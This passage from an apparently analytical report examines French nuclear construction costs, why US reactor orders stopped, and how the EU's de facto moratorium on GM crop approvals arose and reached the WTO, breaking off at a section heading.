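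| Series | Grubler's estimate (1998 francs per kW) | Audited cost (2010 euros per kW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CP0 | 4,900 | 870 |
| CP1 | 5,500 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 6,500 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 6,900 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 8,400 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 11,000–13,300 | 1,440 |
| Rise from first series to last | 2.2–2.7 times | 1.7 times |

Much of the disagreement concerns the last four reactors. Grubler's method works poorly when few plants are under construction, because a small error in the assumed timing then greatly changes the result. He estimated that the second reactor at Civaux cost about 20,000 francs per kilowatt, by far the most in France. But according to the audited accounts, the two Civaux reactors cost almost a quarter less than the two at Chooz, which were of the same series.

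Grubler's figures also include interest during construction, while Escobar Rangel and Lévêque use overnight costs, which exclude it. The last series of reactors took twice as long to build as the first, so interest added more to its cost.

Koomey and colleagues, who include Grubler, also object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. They say that adding these and EDF's full interest would raise the total from €73 billion to €106 billion. This would greatly change the estimate of what the programme cost, but would have less effect on the estimate of how fast costs rose, unless the missing items fell mainly on the later reactors, as interest probably did.

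The figure of 1.5 also depends on which reactors one compares. Civaux cost 1.5 times as much as Fessenheim, the first pair, but Chooz cost almost twice as much. French overnight costs therefore probably rose by between 50 and 100 per cent, and the full bill by somewhat more. (The seven-country study, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, relies on the same French accounts, so it is not an independent check.)

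Both sides attribute the rise in costs to the move to larger and newer designs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that bigger reactors cost more per megawatt, while each additional reactor of the same type cost slightly less than the one before. They also found that reactors with better safety records had cost more. Grubler thinks safety played only a small part, and that the designs changed because EDF wanted larger plants, the manufacturers wanted French components and the CEA wanted a French design. The statistics cannot settle this disagreement, because they cover only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all increased together.

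### Veto points, fuel and demand

France had far fewer veto points (stages at which a person or body can block or delay a decision) than the United States, which probably helped EDF finish the reactors it started. Once EDF had ordered a batch, no licensing board, state commission or county could easily interfere, and the engineers could repeat the same design.

Dependence on imported fuel is a better explanation than veto points for why France kept ordering reactors. An American utility that gave up a reactor could burn domestic coal instead, while France would have had to import more fuel. Avoiding those imports was a reason for the French government to pay for reactors, and it did not apply to American utilities.

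Electricity demand fell short of forecasts in both countries. In 1973 the French commission expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours in 1985, but actual use was about 300. American utilities cancelled reactors when forecasts fell, while EDF kept building and took on more debt. If France had had many private utilities, they might well have cancelled reactors too, even with weak courts and a friendly regulator. Because ownership, finance, regulation and fuel supply all differed between the two countries, comparing them cannot show how much each factor mattered.

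### Why French orders dried up

EDF's surplus eventually became too large to ignore. The commission had forecast demand of 750 terawatt-hours for 2000, but actual demand was about 430. An internal review in the early 1980s concluded that France needed no more reactors to meet demand, but that a few orders would keep the industry alive. EDF ordered only two more reactors after 1986, and the government froze new orders in 1991. By then France was exporting a good deal of its nuclear electricity and encouraging households to use it for heating.

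The main cause of this halt was a lack of demand, so it does not meet the definition of a "de facto moratorium" used for the American and European cases, although Grubler calls it one. Nuclear power's price advantage was also shrinking. In 1997 an official French cost projection included, for the first time, a scenario in which gas plants were as cheap as reactors.

EDF began building again in December 2007 with Flamanville 3, the first French reactor of a new, larger design called the EPR. It expected to spend €3.2 billion and finish in 54 months. By November 2025 the reactor had cost more than €23 billion and was still not running at full power, according to *French Lessons* (2025), a report from the American technology think tank ITIF. Works in Progress puts the overrun at €11 billion, probably because it leaves out interest.

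France still had a single state-controlled utility when this happened, and opponents had few ways to block a site. But many experienced engineers had left during the long gap in orders, suppliers had closed, and the new design was complicated. The independent safety regulator created in 2006 was also stricter than its predecessors, and it halted work at the site for a few weeks in 2008.

The government now wants six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2, at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026) reported that the state audit office estimates their cost at €84 billion and that the first will open in 2038 at the earliest. A subsidised state loan is to cover 60 per cent of the cost, so the plan, unlike Messmer's, needs the European Commission's approval under EU state aid rules. France and the Commission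 have agreed in principle, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches second phase of EPR2 programme* (2026), and EDF expects to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026. On 8 December President Emmanuel Macron's nuclear council also chose sites for eight more reactors, including Creys-Mépieu, where Superphénix once ran.

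## What stopped US orders: regulation, falling demand or poor management

American utilities may have stopped ordering reactors because regulation made them too expensive, because demand for electricity grew more slowly, or because companies managed their projects badly. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by GAO, the auditing office of Congress, lists all three as causes of cancelled and delayed plants, along with the difficulty of raising money and doubts about the future of nuclear power. The case is a precedent for slowing a technology indirectly only if obstacles such as hearings, lawsuits and safety rules caused a good part of the decline in orders. If utilities would have stopped anyway, the case is little evidence of what such obstacles can do.

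### Rules that changed during construction

Jeffrey Heninger blames regulation in his AI Impacts case study. Opponents could not defeat nuclear power in national politics, but the NRC kept tightening its safety rules until utilities stopped building. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger also uses Devanney's estimate, from *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), that American reactors could produce electricity for $30–40 per megawatt-hour under better rules, instead of $70–120. Coal power cost about $50, so on these figures regulation made nuclear power more expensive than coal when it could have been cheaper. Pielke likewise calls the rise in costs a policy choice, because some other countries avoided it.

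Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes how rules could raise construction costs. From 1976 to 1988 the labour cost of a plant rose by 18.7 per cent a year and the cost of materials by 7.7 per cent, while general inflation was 5.5 per cent. More than half of the labour cost went to engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals. At an ordinary power plant, a crew that finds two components in each other's way moves one. At Diablo Canyon in California, the crew had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer and set up on another job for the days or weeks it took to get an approved drawing. This happened thousands of times. Since the design kept changing, contractors often worked for their costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to economise.

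Some companies built nearly the same plant twice, which gives a rough measure of how much regulation added to costs. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 study, compares two such pairs. Apart from some improvements in construction management, the companies meant the later plants to differ only where regulation required it. After inflation, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, finished in 1983, cost about 50 per cent more than St. Lucie 1, finished in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its Byron reactors in Illinois to cost about 90 per cent more than the two at Zion, finished in 1973 and 1974.

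New rules may therefore have added 50 to 90 per cent to the cost of a plant, even for an experienced builder. Costs across the industry rose much more. Reactors finished between 1972 and 1974 generally cost $400–500 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, and the median for those under construction in 1983 was $1,725. The rules may have hurt inexperienced builders more. A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress attributes a larger increase of 176 per cent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

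### Demand and money before the accident

Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey argued in 2013 that the industry was in serious economic trouble before Three Mile Island. Koomey and colleagues repeat the argument and point out that 40 per cent of all cancellations came before the accident. They accept that the accident raised costs through new rules and longer construction, but think people overestimate its importance.

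By the end of September 1974 US utilities had already deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine because they expected to sell less power and inflation made it hard to raise capital, according to a passage quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Electricity demand had grown by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, but grew by only 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982. The average utility's spare capacity at peak demand rose from about 21 per cent to about 33 per cent, even though utilities had cancelled or deferred so many plants.

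The Tennessee Valley Authority's experience helps separate the effect of weak demand from that of a shortage of money. It was a federal agency with no shareholders, and the EIA notes that it had no trouble raising capital. It still cancelled four reactors in 1982, citing lower demand forecasts as a reason for each.

When the EIA asked utilities why they had cancelled 100 reactors, they did not give regulation as the only reason for any of them. They cancelled five solely because they could not raise money on reasonable terms, and five solely because another source of power had become cheaper. But the EIA reasoned that longer licensing could push a utility towards coal because a coal plant would be ready in time, and that new safety requirements could eliminate a reactor's cost advantage or make it impossible to finance. A manager who cited finance or cheaper coal might therefore have been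 describing an effect of regulation.

### Where the extra money went

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the increase in the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant between 1976 and 1987 was in indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than in the plant itself. It used Department of Energy data that divide the plant's cost into 61 items.

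They then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, because they could calculate its cost from published drawings. In 1987 workers installed about 40 per cent less steel and 50 per cent less concrete per hour than in 1976. Productivity fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in the construction industry overall. Between 1987 and 2017 a new design, the AP1000, raised costs further. Its steel shell and concrete shield are separated by a gap that lets air cool the reactor in an emergency, so each has to be thicker.

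| Cost increase | Cause | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole plant, 1976–1987 | Engineering, supervision and other indirect costs | 72% |
| Whole plant, 1976–1987 | Equipment, materials and the labour to install them | 28% |
| Containment building, 1976–2017 | Research and development, including new designs | about 30% |
| Containment building, 1976–2017 | Safety inspections and controls that interrupted work | about 30% |
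| Containment building, 1976–2017 | Other losses of productivity on site | about 40% |

The table does not show how much regulation contributed to the cost of a nuclear plant. The Institute for Progress treats the 30 per cent for safety inspections as regulation's minimum contribution to the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the figure refers to the direct cost of one building, which made up 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's cost in those years. It also leaves out some effects of regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted part of the slowdown caused by stricter quality standards as research and development, and they concede that safety rules may have contributed indirectly to the other losses of productivity.

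There is better evidence that poor management mattered. In a 1980 study, craft workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours because of other crews or crowded work areas, and less than 6 hours redoing work. Design changes can disrupt deliveries too, but a builder that cannot supply its crews with tools is also poorly managed.

Costs also varied greatly between companies under the same federal rules. Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina cost $840 per kilowatt and Shoreham about $3,500, both in 1982 dollars and without interest. Part of the difference was regional, since plants in the Northeast cost 30 to 40 per cent more than others. Experience also lowered the cost of a utility's next plant, by 8 to 10 per cent for each site on which it had already built, according to an analysis by Charles Komanoff in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic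 Future*.

But bad management cannot explain why everyone stopped ordering reactors, because competent builders stopped too. Duke Power, among the cheapest builders in the country, cancelled five reactors in 1982, three at Perkins and two at Cherokee.

### The dispute over cost data

All three explanations assume that reactors did not have to become so expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, contains the largest collection of data against critics' frequent claim that nuclear costs rise wherever companies build reactors. It gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, which make up 58 per cent of all reactors built worldwide. The main earlier studies together covered 26 per cent. Costs rose steeply in the United States, more slowly in many other countries,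 and fell in some countries and periods. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Koomey and colleagues reject this conclusion, objecting that the study leaves out interest costs and uses data selectively. For example, a graph comparing reactors with renewable energy omits West Germany, Canada and India, where nuclear costs rose. The study also relies on the disputed French audit figures. The falling costs of the 1950s and 1960s come from small demonstration plants and from reactors that manufacturers sold at a fixed price, and these are a poor guide to the cost of later reactors. Among modern reactors, costs fell only in South Korea.

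Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Sussex, made similar objections in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*. They note that, by the study's own figures, interest made up 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an average American reactor. They prefer their own sample of 180 reactors, for which every figure has a public source. More than 97 per cent of these went over budget, and the median overrun was 65 per cent. In a wider comparison, the average overrun was 117 per cent for reactors and 13 per cent for coal, gas and similar plants.

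Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that interest rates and financing arrangements differ so much between countries and decades that they would obscure any trend in construction costs. They also accused their critics of confusing such a trend with the gap between estimates and final costs. The two are different. If a country budgets $1 billion for each of ten reactors and pays $2 billion for each, all ten are 100 per cent over budget, but the cost has not risen from one reactor to the next.

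Overnight costs are the better measure of whether reactors became harder to build, while total costs are the better measure of whether a utility should have bought one. Overnight costs have a serious drawback for judging the effect of regulation because they exclude the interest a utility pays during a delay. The dispute changes little for the United States, where both sides agree that costs rose sharply. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for each of the four most common American designs, and that the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four.

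### South Korea

The claim that reactor costs can fall depends heavily on South Korea. Overnight costs there fell by about half after the first reactor, begun in 1971. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* attributes this to a late start with large imported designs and, above all, to a single utility that designs, builds and runs every plant.

The figures come from that utility, and no outsider has audited them. Gilbert and colleagues found that the number of Korean reactors varies between 24 and 28 within the study, although the country had only 24 in 2014, so some of the costs may be estimates for unfinished plants. They add that the latest Korean reactors, at around $2,000 per kilowatt, cost about as much as the more expensive reactors that other countries started in the 1970s.

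South Korea nevertheless builds far more cheaply than the United States. The MIT Climate Portal puts its costs, like those of China, India and Russia, well below $3,000 per kilowatt, less than half the official American estimate of $7,030. Construction costs have fallen in China too. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (2025) finds that they have halved since 2000 and credits domestic suppliers, standard designs, coordinated regulation and long-term government commitments.

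These countries show that rising costs are not inevitable, which supports blaming either American regulation or American management. The comparison does not help to decide between the two, because South Korea had both stable rules and a single experienced builder with a standard design. It does weaken the purely economic explanation. Slow growth in demand can stop orders, but it does not explain why an American reactor costs more than twice as much as a Korean one.

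### The last orders, coal plants and cheap gas

The dates do not fit the simplest version of the regulatory explanation. Orders peaked from 1972 to 1974, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and while the regulator was rapidly adding requirements. Utilities may have kept ordering reactors only because they did not yet know what those requirements would cost. But orders then collapsed within a year, and the sudden changes in that period were in demand and finance.

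The dates fit even worse with the view that Three Mile Island was decisive. Utilities placed their last orders in 1978, the year before the accident, and by 1984 they had cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors ordered since 1975. The Breakthrough Institute article by Nordhaus describes how costs soared after the accident and says the United States stopped building reactors "as a result".

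The comparison with coal plants gives more support to the regulatory explanation. Weak demand and expensive capital should have hurt every large plant, but utilities cancelled far more reactors than coal plants. There was still a market for large plants. In 1982 utilities planned to complete 43,000 megawatts of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11,000 megawatts of nuclear.

Utilities had good reasons to stop ordering reactors. Between 1971 and the early 1980s, the cost of a typical reactor rose about fourfold after inflation, and that of a coal plant about threefold. (Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reports more than a fivefold rise for reactors, but its own figures for typical plants give about four.) Coal plants took about five years to build throughout this period, while the time for a reactor doubled from five years to ten. The EIA concluded in 1982 that new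 reactors would have a clear cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states. In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

When gas became cheap, utilities had another reason not to order reactors. Kemp and Van Doren (2022), in *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, attribute nuclear power's failure to compete with fossil fuels to its high capital costs. Heninger's figures allow a test of how much lower construction costs would have helped. Suppose that American nuclear electricity costs $150 per megawatt-hour and that construction accounts for 80 per cent of this. Korean construction costs are about a quarter of American ones, so the price would fall to

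(0.80 × $150) / 4 + (0.20 × $150) = $30 + $30 = $60

Gas power cost $40–70 in the same comparison. Even a reform that cut construction costs by three-quarters would only have made reactors competitive with gas, so high costs and cheap gas were each enough to keep most utilities from ordering. A utility worried about air pollution or rising gas prices might still have ordered a reactor.

### What the opponents intended

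Heninger leaves open whether activists deliberately used regulation to slow nuclear power or whether the NRC had no incentive to get plants built. Deciding this would require knowing what people at the agency wanted in the 1960s and 1970s.

Opponents meant to stop particular plants, and sometimes did. Local protests ended a project at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, in the early 1960s. Residents fought the Bell Station plant in New York because they feared that warm water would damage Cayuga Lake, and its owner cancelled the plant in 1972. But such direct victories were rare. The EIA attributes only six of the 100 cancellations to a state's refusal to certify a plant.

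Rules that applied to every reactor had the larger effect, and opponents had less control over them. Opponents helped start the review of emergency cooling systems, for example, but the regulator wrote the standards. Many rules also followed from real discoveries. Nobody had considered earthquakes in the design of nuclear plants before one was proposed at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault. Experts who spoke to GAO in the late 1980s blamed rising costs partly on outdated licensing and partly on unexpected actions by state agencies and public interest groups, which suggests that opponents contributed but were not the main cause.

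Some activists probably hoped to make reactors too expensive to build. They could not have planned the oil embargo, the jump in interest rates or the fall in demand, and without these they would have faced a much stronger industry.

### How much each cause explains

The causes changed in importance over time. Weak demand and expensive capital are enough to explain the collapse in reactor orders in 1974 and 1975, because utilities cut back all kinds of plants. Even the Tennessee Valley Authority, which could borrow freely, later had more reactors on order than it needed. At most, regulation led utilities to cut reactors first.

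Regulation explains more of the lack of orders in the 1980s, when utilities still planned large coal plants but no new reactors. The best explanation for that choice is that nuclear construction was expensive and unpredictable, and changing rules were probably the largest single cause of both problems. Experience at the St. Lucie and Byron plants suggests that rule changes could add half or more to the cost of a well-run project. Poor management explains much of the difference between good projects and disastrous ones, and the disastrous ones frightened investors away from the whole industry. From the 1990s, cheap gas would have kept most utilities from ordering reactors even if the NRC had relaxed its rules.

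The coal plans of 1982 also give an idea of how many nuclear orders the obstacles prevented. If a third of that capacity had been nuclear instead, utilities would have completed about 13 more large reactors over four years. They had ordered more than 40 in 1973 alone. So the obstacles may have prevented a modest number of orders in the 1980s, but the boom would have ended even under lighter regulation.

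## How the EU stopped approving GM crops, 1990–2003

Companies were still applying to sell GM crops in the EU when approvals stopped, whereas American utilities stopped ordering reactors partly because they needed less power. The decisions of governments and the European Commission therefore mostly explain the European halt. They ruled on applications together under Directive 90/220, which remained in force until October 2002.

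### A procedure with missing deadlines

A crop to which at least one government objected had to pass six steps, and several of them had no deadline:

| Step | Who acted | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Authority of one member state | 90 days, not counting waits for information |
| Objections | Authorities of the other states | 60 days |
| Draft decision and committee vote | Commission drafts, states vote | None for the draft; the chairman could set one for the vote |
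| Proposal to ministers | Council | Three months |
| Adoption if the Council had not acted | Commission | None |
| Final consent | Authority of the first state | None |

The fixed time limits add up to about eight months. But the Council of the European Communities set no deadline for the Commission to draft or adopt a decision, or for the first state to give its final consent. The procedure as a whole had no maximum length, as Wüger (2006) notes in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, a lawyer's guide to the later trade dispute.

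The final consent was supposed to be a formality, since the state that had forwarded the application had to give it once the Commission had approved the crop. Growing the crop could require one more decision. In France, for example, farmers could plant only varieties that the agriculture ministry had listed in an official seed catalogue.

### Bt176 maize

In November 1994 the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which soon became part of Novartis, applied in France to sell a maize called Bt176. The plant makes a toxin that kills the European corn borer, an insect pest. It also contains a gene for herbicide tolerance and, left over from the laboratory, a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin. *Swings and roundabouts* (Marris 2000), a study of French policy on GM crops, describes this as the first application to put a major GM crop on the European market for all uses.

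France had received nine of the first 15 European applications and, by 1996, had hosted more than 30 per cent of the EU's field trials. The French authorities forwarded the Bt176 file to the Commission in March 1995 with a favourable opinion. Seven member states objected. A year later the Commission consulted the committee of member-state representatives in writing, but the committee did not deliver an opinion.

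The proposal then went to the environment ministers. At their meeting in June 1996, only France supported it, 13 states opposed it and one abstained. France had ten of the 87 votes, and the opponents had between 67 and 75, depending on which state abstained.

Even that many votes could not defeat the proposal, because the treaty allowed the Council to change a Commission proposal only unanimously, and France supported it. When the three months ran out, the decision would return to the Commission.

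The Commission hesitated to overrule the ministers. Austria had sent it new evidence of possible risks, and the prospect of approval had started a heated debate about a "democratic deficit" in the EU, as the Brussels newspaper European Voice (1996) reported. Environment Commissioner Ritt Bjerregaard asked three scientific committees whether the maize was dangerous. They found nothing new that would justify a different decision, and on 18 December 1996 the Commission announced that it would approve Bt176.

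In the formal approval, *Commission Decision of 23 January 1997* (1997), the European Commission saw no reason to believe that the added genes would harm people or the environment. It reasoned that if insects became resistant to the toxin, farmers could control them by other means. Seed packages had to mention the protection against corn borers and the herbicide tolerance, but the Commission saw no safety grounds for a label stating that the maize was genetically modified.

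France signed its consent on 4 February 1997, 27 months after the application. The consent followed the written procedure, although nearly every government opposed it. But Marris considers commercial and political pressure a key factor, since ships carrying American GM maize were already waiting to unload in European ports. In April the European Parliament voted 407 to 2 to accuse the Commission of putting such pressures before health and the environment.

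The Commission approved the last crops before the freeze without having to overrule the member states' committee. CORDIS's *Decision to allow GMO products to be marketed*, a notice from the EU's research news service, reports that the committee voted in favour of four of them, three kinds of maize and an oilseed rape. One was Monsanto's MON 810 maize, which the European Commission approved in its *Commission Decision of 22 April 1998* (1998). Governments with a qualified majority of the votes were therefore still willing to approve GM crops in the spring of 1998, although public opinion had begun to turn more than a year earlier.

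### Mad cows, unlabelled soya and public opinion

In March 1996 the British health minister announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, might have spread from cattle to people. Two weeks later the Commission approved the first GM crop for import, a Monsanto soya bean that tolerates the herbicide Roundup. The first American shipments arrived that November. Greenpeace launched a campaign across Europe, activists blockaded ships and warehouses in French ports, and the newspaper *Libération* ran the front-page headline "Beware of mad soya!"

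The campaigners' best argument was that nobody had asked consumers. The imported soya and maize carried no label, and Greenpeace said they would end up in 60 per cent of processed foods. The EU adopted labelling rules in January 1997, but they did not apply to the soya and maize it had already approved, which made up most of the GM food on sale. The EU did not require labels on these until May 1998. Food companies also complained that the rules were unclear and hard to apply.

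Opposition to GM products grew in nearly every EU country between 1996 and 1999, in most by at least ten percentage points. It rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Many people, at least in France and Greece, were therefore already opposed before the first shipments arrived.

Some of the events that drew attention to GM food had no logical link to it. BSE, a cattle disease, spread through feed and did not involve genetic modification. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, but she was a clone, and her birth provided no evidence about the safety of GM maize. The soya shipments, the missing labels and the approval of Bt176 did directly concern GM crops.

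Scientists and officials often complained that the public was confusing BSE with GM food. Marris thinks they misunderstood the comparison. People in focus groups in several European countries had learned from BSE that nobody can foresee all the long-term effects of a new product, that commercial interests win when the science is uncertain, and that the authorities act too late once evidence of harm appears. They did not claim that BSE and GM food were biologically connected. Their concern was whether to trust regulators, and the approval of Bt176 while the ships were waiting probably made that harder.

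The surveys cannot show how much each event contributed, because so many happened between the two dates. GM crops were also an easy target for campaigners, partly because those of the 1990s mainly helped farmers and shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing them. The major supermarket chains removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, under pressure from campaigners.

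Green parties meanwhile entered government in several countries. Dominique Voynet, who led the French Greens, became France's environment minister in 1997, and the Green politician Jürgen Trittin became Germany's in 1998. Campaigners now had allies in the Council meetings where environment ministers voted on GM crops.

### The French reversals

Green ministers were only part of the reason governments changed their minds. In France, the centre-right prime minister Alain Juppé announced on 12 February 1997 that farmers would not be allowed to grow Bt176 maize, eight days after France had signed its consent to it. Importing, selling and eating the maize remained legal. The government never gave an official reason for the decision, though Juppé's environment minister, Corinne Lepage, had written to him about the environmental risks. The chairman of the scientific committee that had recommended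 the maize resigned the day after the announcement.

The left-wing government that took office that year, which included the Greens, reversed the decision in November and in February 1998 authorised three Bt176 varieties for planting. In July 1998 it accepted two more kinds of GM maize but announced a two-year moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape, which can cross with wild relatives. In September the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, suspended the authorisation of the three varieties after appeals from Greenpeace and others. The court accepted the argument that the government seemed not to have applied the precautionary principle, under which an authority may act against a serious risk before the science is certain.

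Marris argues that these contradictory decisions were themselves a major cause of the controversy. Each one put GM maize back in the news and made the authorities seem unsure whether it was safe.

French farmers became wary too. They grew about 1,600 hectares of Bt176 in 1998, far less than Novartis had hoped. In 1999, when 12 other GM varieties were still legal, they planted 74 hectares. The Conseil d'État upheld the permission for Bt176 in November 2000, but by then the French market for GM seed had largely disappeared. The company had no plans to sell GM maize seed in France because farmers were unwilling to plant it.

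### National bans on approved crops

Austria, Luxembourg and Italy had failed to stop the approval of Bt176, but they banned it in February and March 1997 under the directive's safeguard clause.

Six states eventually imposed nine such bans. The European Commission (2005) lists eight that were still in force years later. Austria had banned three kinds of maize, and Germany and Luxembourg had banned one each. France had banned two kinds of oilseed rape, and Greece had banned one.

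The directive required a decision on each ban within three months, through the same committee and Council procedure used for approvals. The EU's scientific committees examined the governments' evidence and did not think it changed the original risk assessments. The governments kept their bans anyway, and, as Wüger points out, the Commission did not use its power to take them to court. Governments therefore learned that they could keep out an approved crop without penalty.

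### The Environment Council of June 1999

The environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 and reached a political agreement to tighten Directive 90/220. Risk assessments would also have to cover indirect and delayed effects, as the British minister Michael Meacher told Parliament (Hansard (1999)). France, Italy and Ireland abstained.

France wanted approvals to stop until further rules were in place. Voynet had promoted this position, and she had gained influence in the government less than two weeks earlier, when the Greens won about 10 per cent of the French vote in the European elections. Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg joined France's declaration, and seven other states issued a separate one.

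The two texts, which eu.dk reproduces, set different conditions. The five wanted rules on labelling and traceability, so the EU could satisfy them by passing a law. They also spoke of restoring "public and market confidence", a goal separate from safety. The seven would authorise no GM product until someone had demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment. Taken literally, their condition was stricter, since no study can prove that a crop will never do harm. In practice, each government could decide when the evidence was good enough. The seven also promised to apply the principles of the revised directive at once, "to the extent legally possible".

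Some governments' actions did not match their position. The Commission was still reviewing applications that France, Italy and Ireland had forwarded to it. According to CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*, Bjerregaard wrote to ask the three governments whether they meant to withdraw the applications, and the Commission said it did not favour a general suspension.

### Why thirty votes were not enough

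The treaty gave the fifteen states these votes in the Council:

| Position in June 1999 | States and votes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend authorisations | France 10, Italy 10, Greece 5, Denmark 3, Luxembourg 2 | 30 |
| No authorisation until proved harmless | Germany 10, Spain 8, Belgium 5, Netherlands 5, Austria 4, Sweden 4, Finland 3 | 39 |
| Signed neither declaration | United Kingdom 10, Portugal 5, Ireland 3 | 18 |

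Since a proposal needed 62 votes, the number required to block one was

87 − 62 + 1 = 26

The five had four more votes than they needed to block a qualified majority. They could still have blocked one if they had lost either Denmark or Luxembourg, but not if they had lost both, or any one of the other three. If the seven also voted against a crop, it could get at most 18 votes.

The Bt176 case had shown that a blocking minority could not stop the Commission. Opponents of that maize had at least 67 votes in 1996, more than twice as many as the five states had in 1999, but the Commission still approved it. Even the twelve states that signed the two declarations, with 69 votes, could not have formally rejected a proposal if one government supported it.

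The freeze therefore depended on the Commission not using its power, and it did not use it after June 1999. Margot Wallström, who succeeded Bjerregaard that autumn, wanted approvals to resume. She planned to ask ministers to authorise crops that scientists had cleared, if the companies agreed to follow the planned tracing and labelling rules before they became law. But she would not impose decisions on the member states, according to FWi's *New commissioner seeks GM deal* (1999), a report in the British farming press. This allowed the five governments to block approvals, although the directive gave them no veto.

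The Commission's experience with Bt176 probably explains much of this restraint. When it overruled the ministers to approve that crop, Parliament rebuked it and several countries imposed bans that it was unwilling to fight. Had it approved another crop in the same way in 1999, it would have faced twelve governments that had publicly committed to caution. But it also had to consider biotechnology companies, which might sue if it withheld approval, and the United States, whose exports were at stake.

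### What happened to a pending application

Most applications stalled because, as Wüger describes, several states repeatedly asked the applicant for more data at different stages of the procedure. Each request by the national authority that first reviewed the application stopped that authority's 90-day clock. Once a file reached Brussels, the Commission had no deadline for submitting a draft.

Many companies tried to speed up approval by volunteering to meet some requirements of the new directive before it took effect. The EU adopted that directive in March 2001, with France and Italy abstaining, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2001). When it replaced the old directive in October 2002, applicants had to update their files and the authorities had to assess them again. A company that had applied in 1998 could therefore be back at an earlier stage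 four years later, even though no one had refused its crop.

A few crops won the Commission's approval but were blocked at the last step, when France refused to sign the final consent. France had itself forwarded these crops to Brussels with a favourable opinion, but it withheld its signature to enforce its moratorium on crops such as oilseed rape. Because the signature would have opened the whole EU market, the refusal also kept the crops out of the other fourteen countries, whereas a safeguard ban would have closed only the French market.

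The Commission complained to France that this broke the directive. In March 2000 the European Court of Justice confirmed, in the Bt176 case, that a state which had forwarded an application with a favourable opinion had to carry out the Commission's decision unless there was new information about a risk, in which case the state could stop the procedure until the Commission had decided again. The ruling did not restart approvals.

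The EU stopped approving GM crops without issuing a general order to do so. The United States, which later challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization, admitted that it knew of no single decree or law behind it, according to the WTO panel's report. The EU argued that each delay had a legitimate reason, such as missing data or the change in legislation. This may well have been true of some applications, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the EU approved no products between October 1998 and May 2003.

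The condition for resuming approvals also became harder to meet. Wallström had suggested that the freeze might end in 2000. That December, just after the EU agreed on the new directive, she said that governments wanted to see further legislative proposals before they even considered ending it, according to *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001* (2000), a news story republished by the campaign group GMWatch. The five governments had demanded rules on labelling and traceability in June 1999, and the EU completed them in September 2003.

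### October 1998 or June 1999

Press reports dated the start of the de facto moratorium differently. Smith (1999) wrote in the *Financial Times* on 23 November 1999 that it had lasted 18 months, which puts its start shortly after the Commission's last approvals of food crops, in April 1998. A story that GMWatch republished more than a year later also called the moratorium 18 months old, but that count starts with the declarations of June 1999.

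A third date is October 1998, when the EU last approved a GM product of any kind. The United States and the other complainants used this date because they objected to the lack of approvals, whatever the motive. The WTO panel chose 1999 instead, according to USTR's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006), an American government summary of the case.

One advantage of the earlier dates is that they include France's refusals, which began in 1998. But the lack of approvals in late 1998 did not yet prove a freeze. The EU had approved 18 products in seven years, about one every five months, and Bt176 alone had taken more than two years, so a gap of eight months could have been an ordinary delay. In June 1999, a group of governments large enough to block the Council first announced that they intended to stop approvals.

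## The WTO ruling and the partial reopening of GMO approvals, 2003–2026

On 13 May 2003 the United States and Canada asked the EU for formal talks at the WTO, the first step in a trade complaint. Argentina followed a day later. The talks did not settle the dispute, and in August the WTO set up a single panel to hear all three cases. The three governments challenged the general moratorium, the delays to particular crops and the national safeguard bans, but not the EU's approval law.

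The panel took three years instead of the six months it was supposed to take, because all the parties kept asking for more time and because it consulted scientific experts. By the time it published its findings in September 2006, the EU had been approving GM products again for more than two years.

### Finding a moratorium that nobody had adopted

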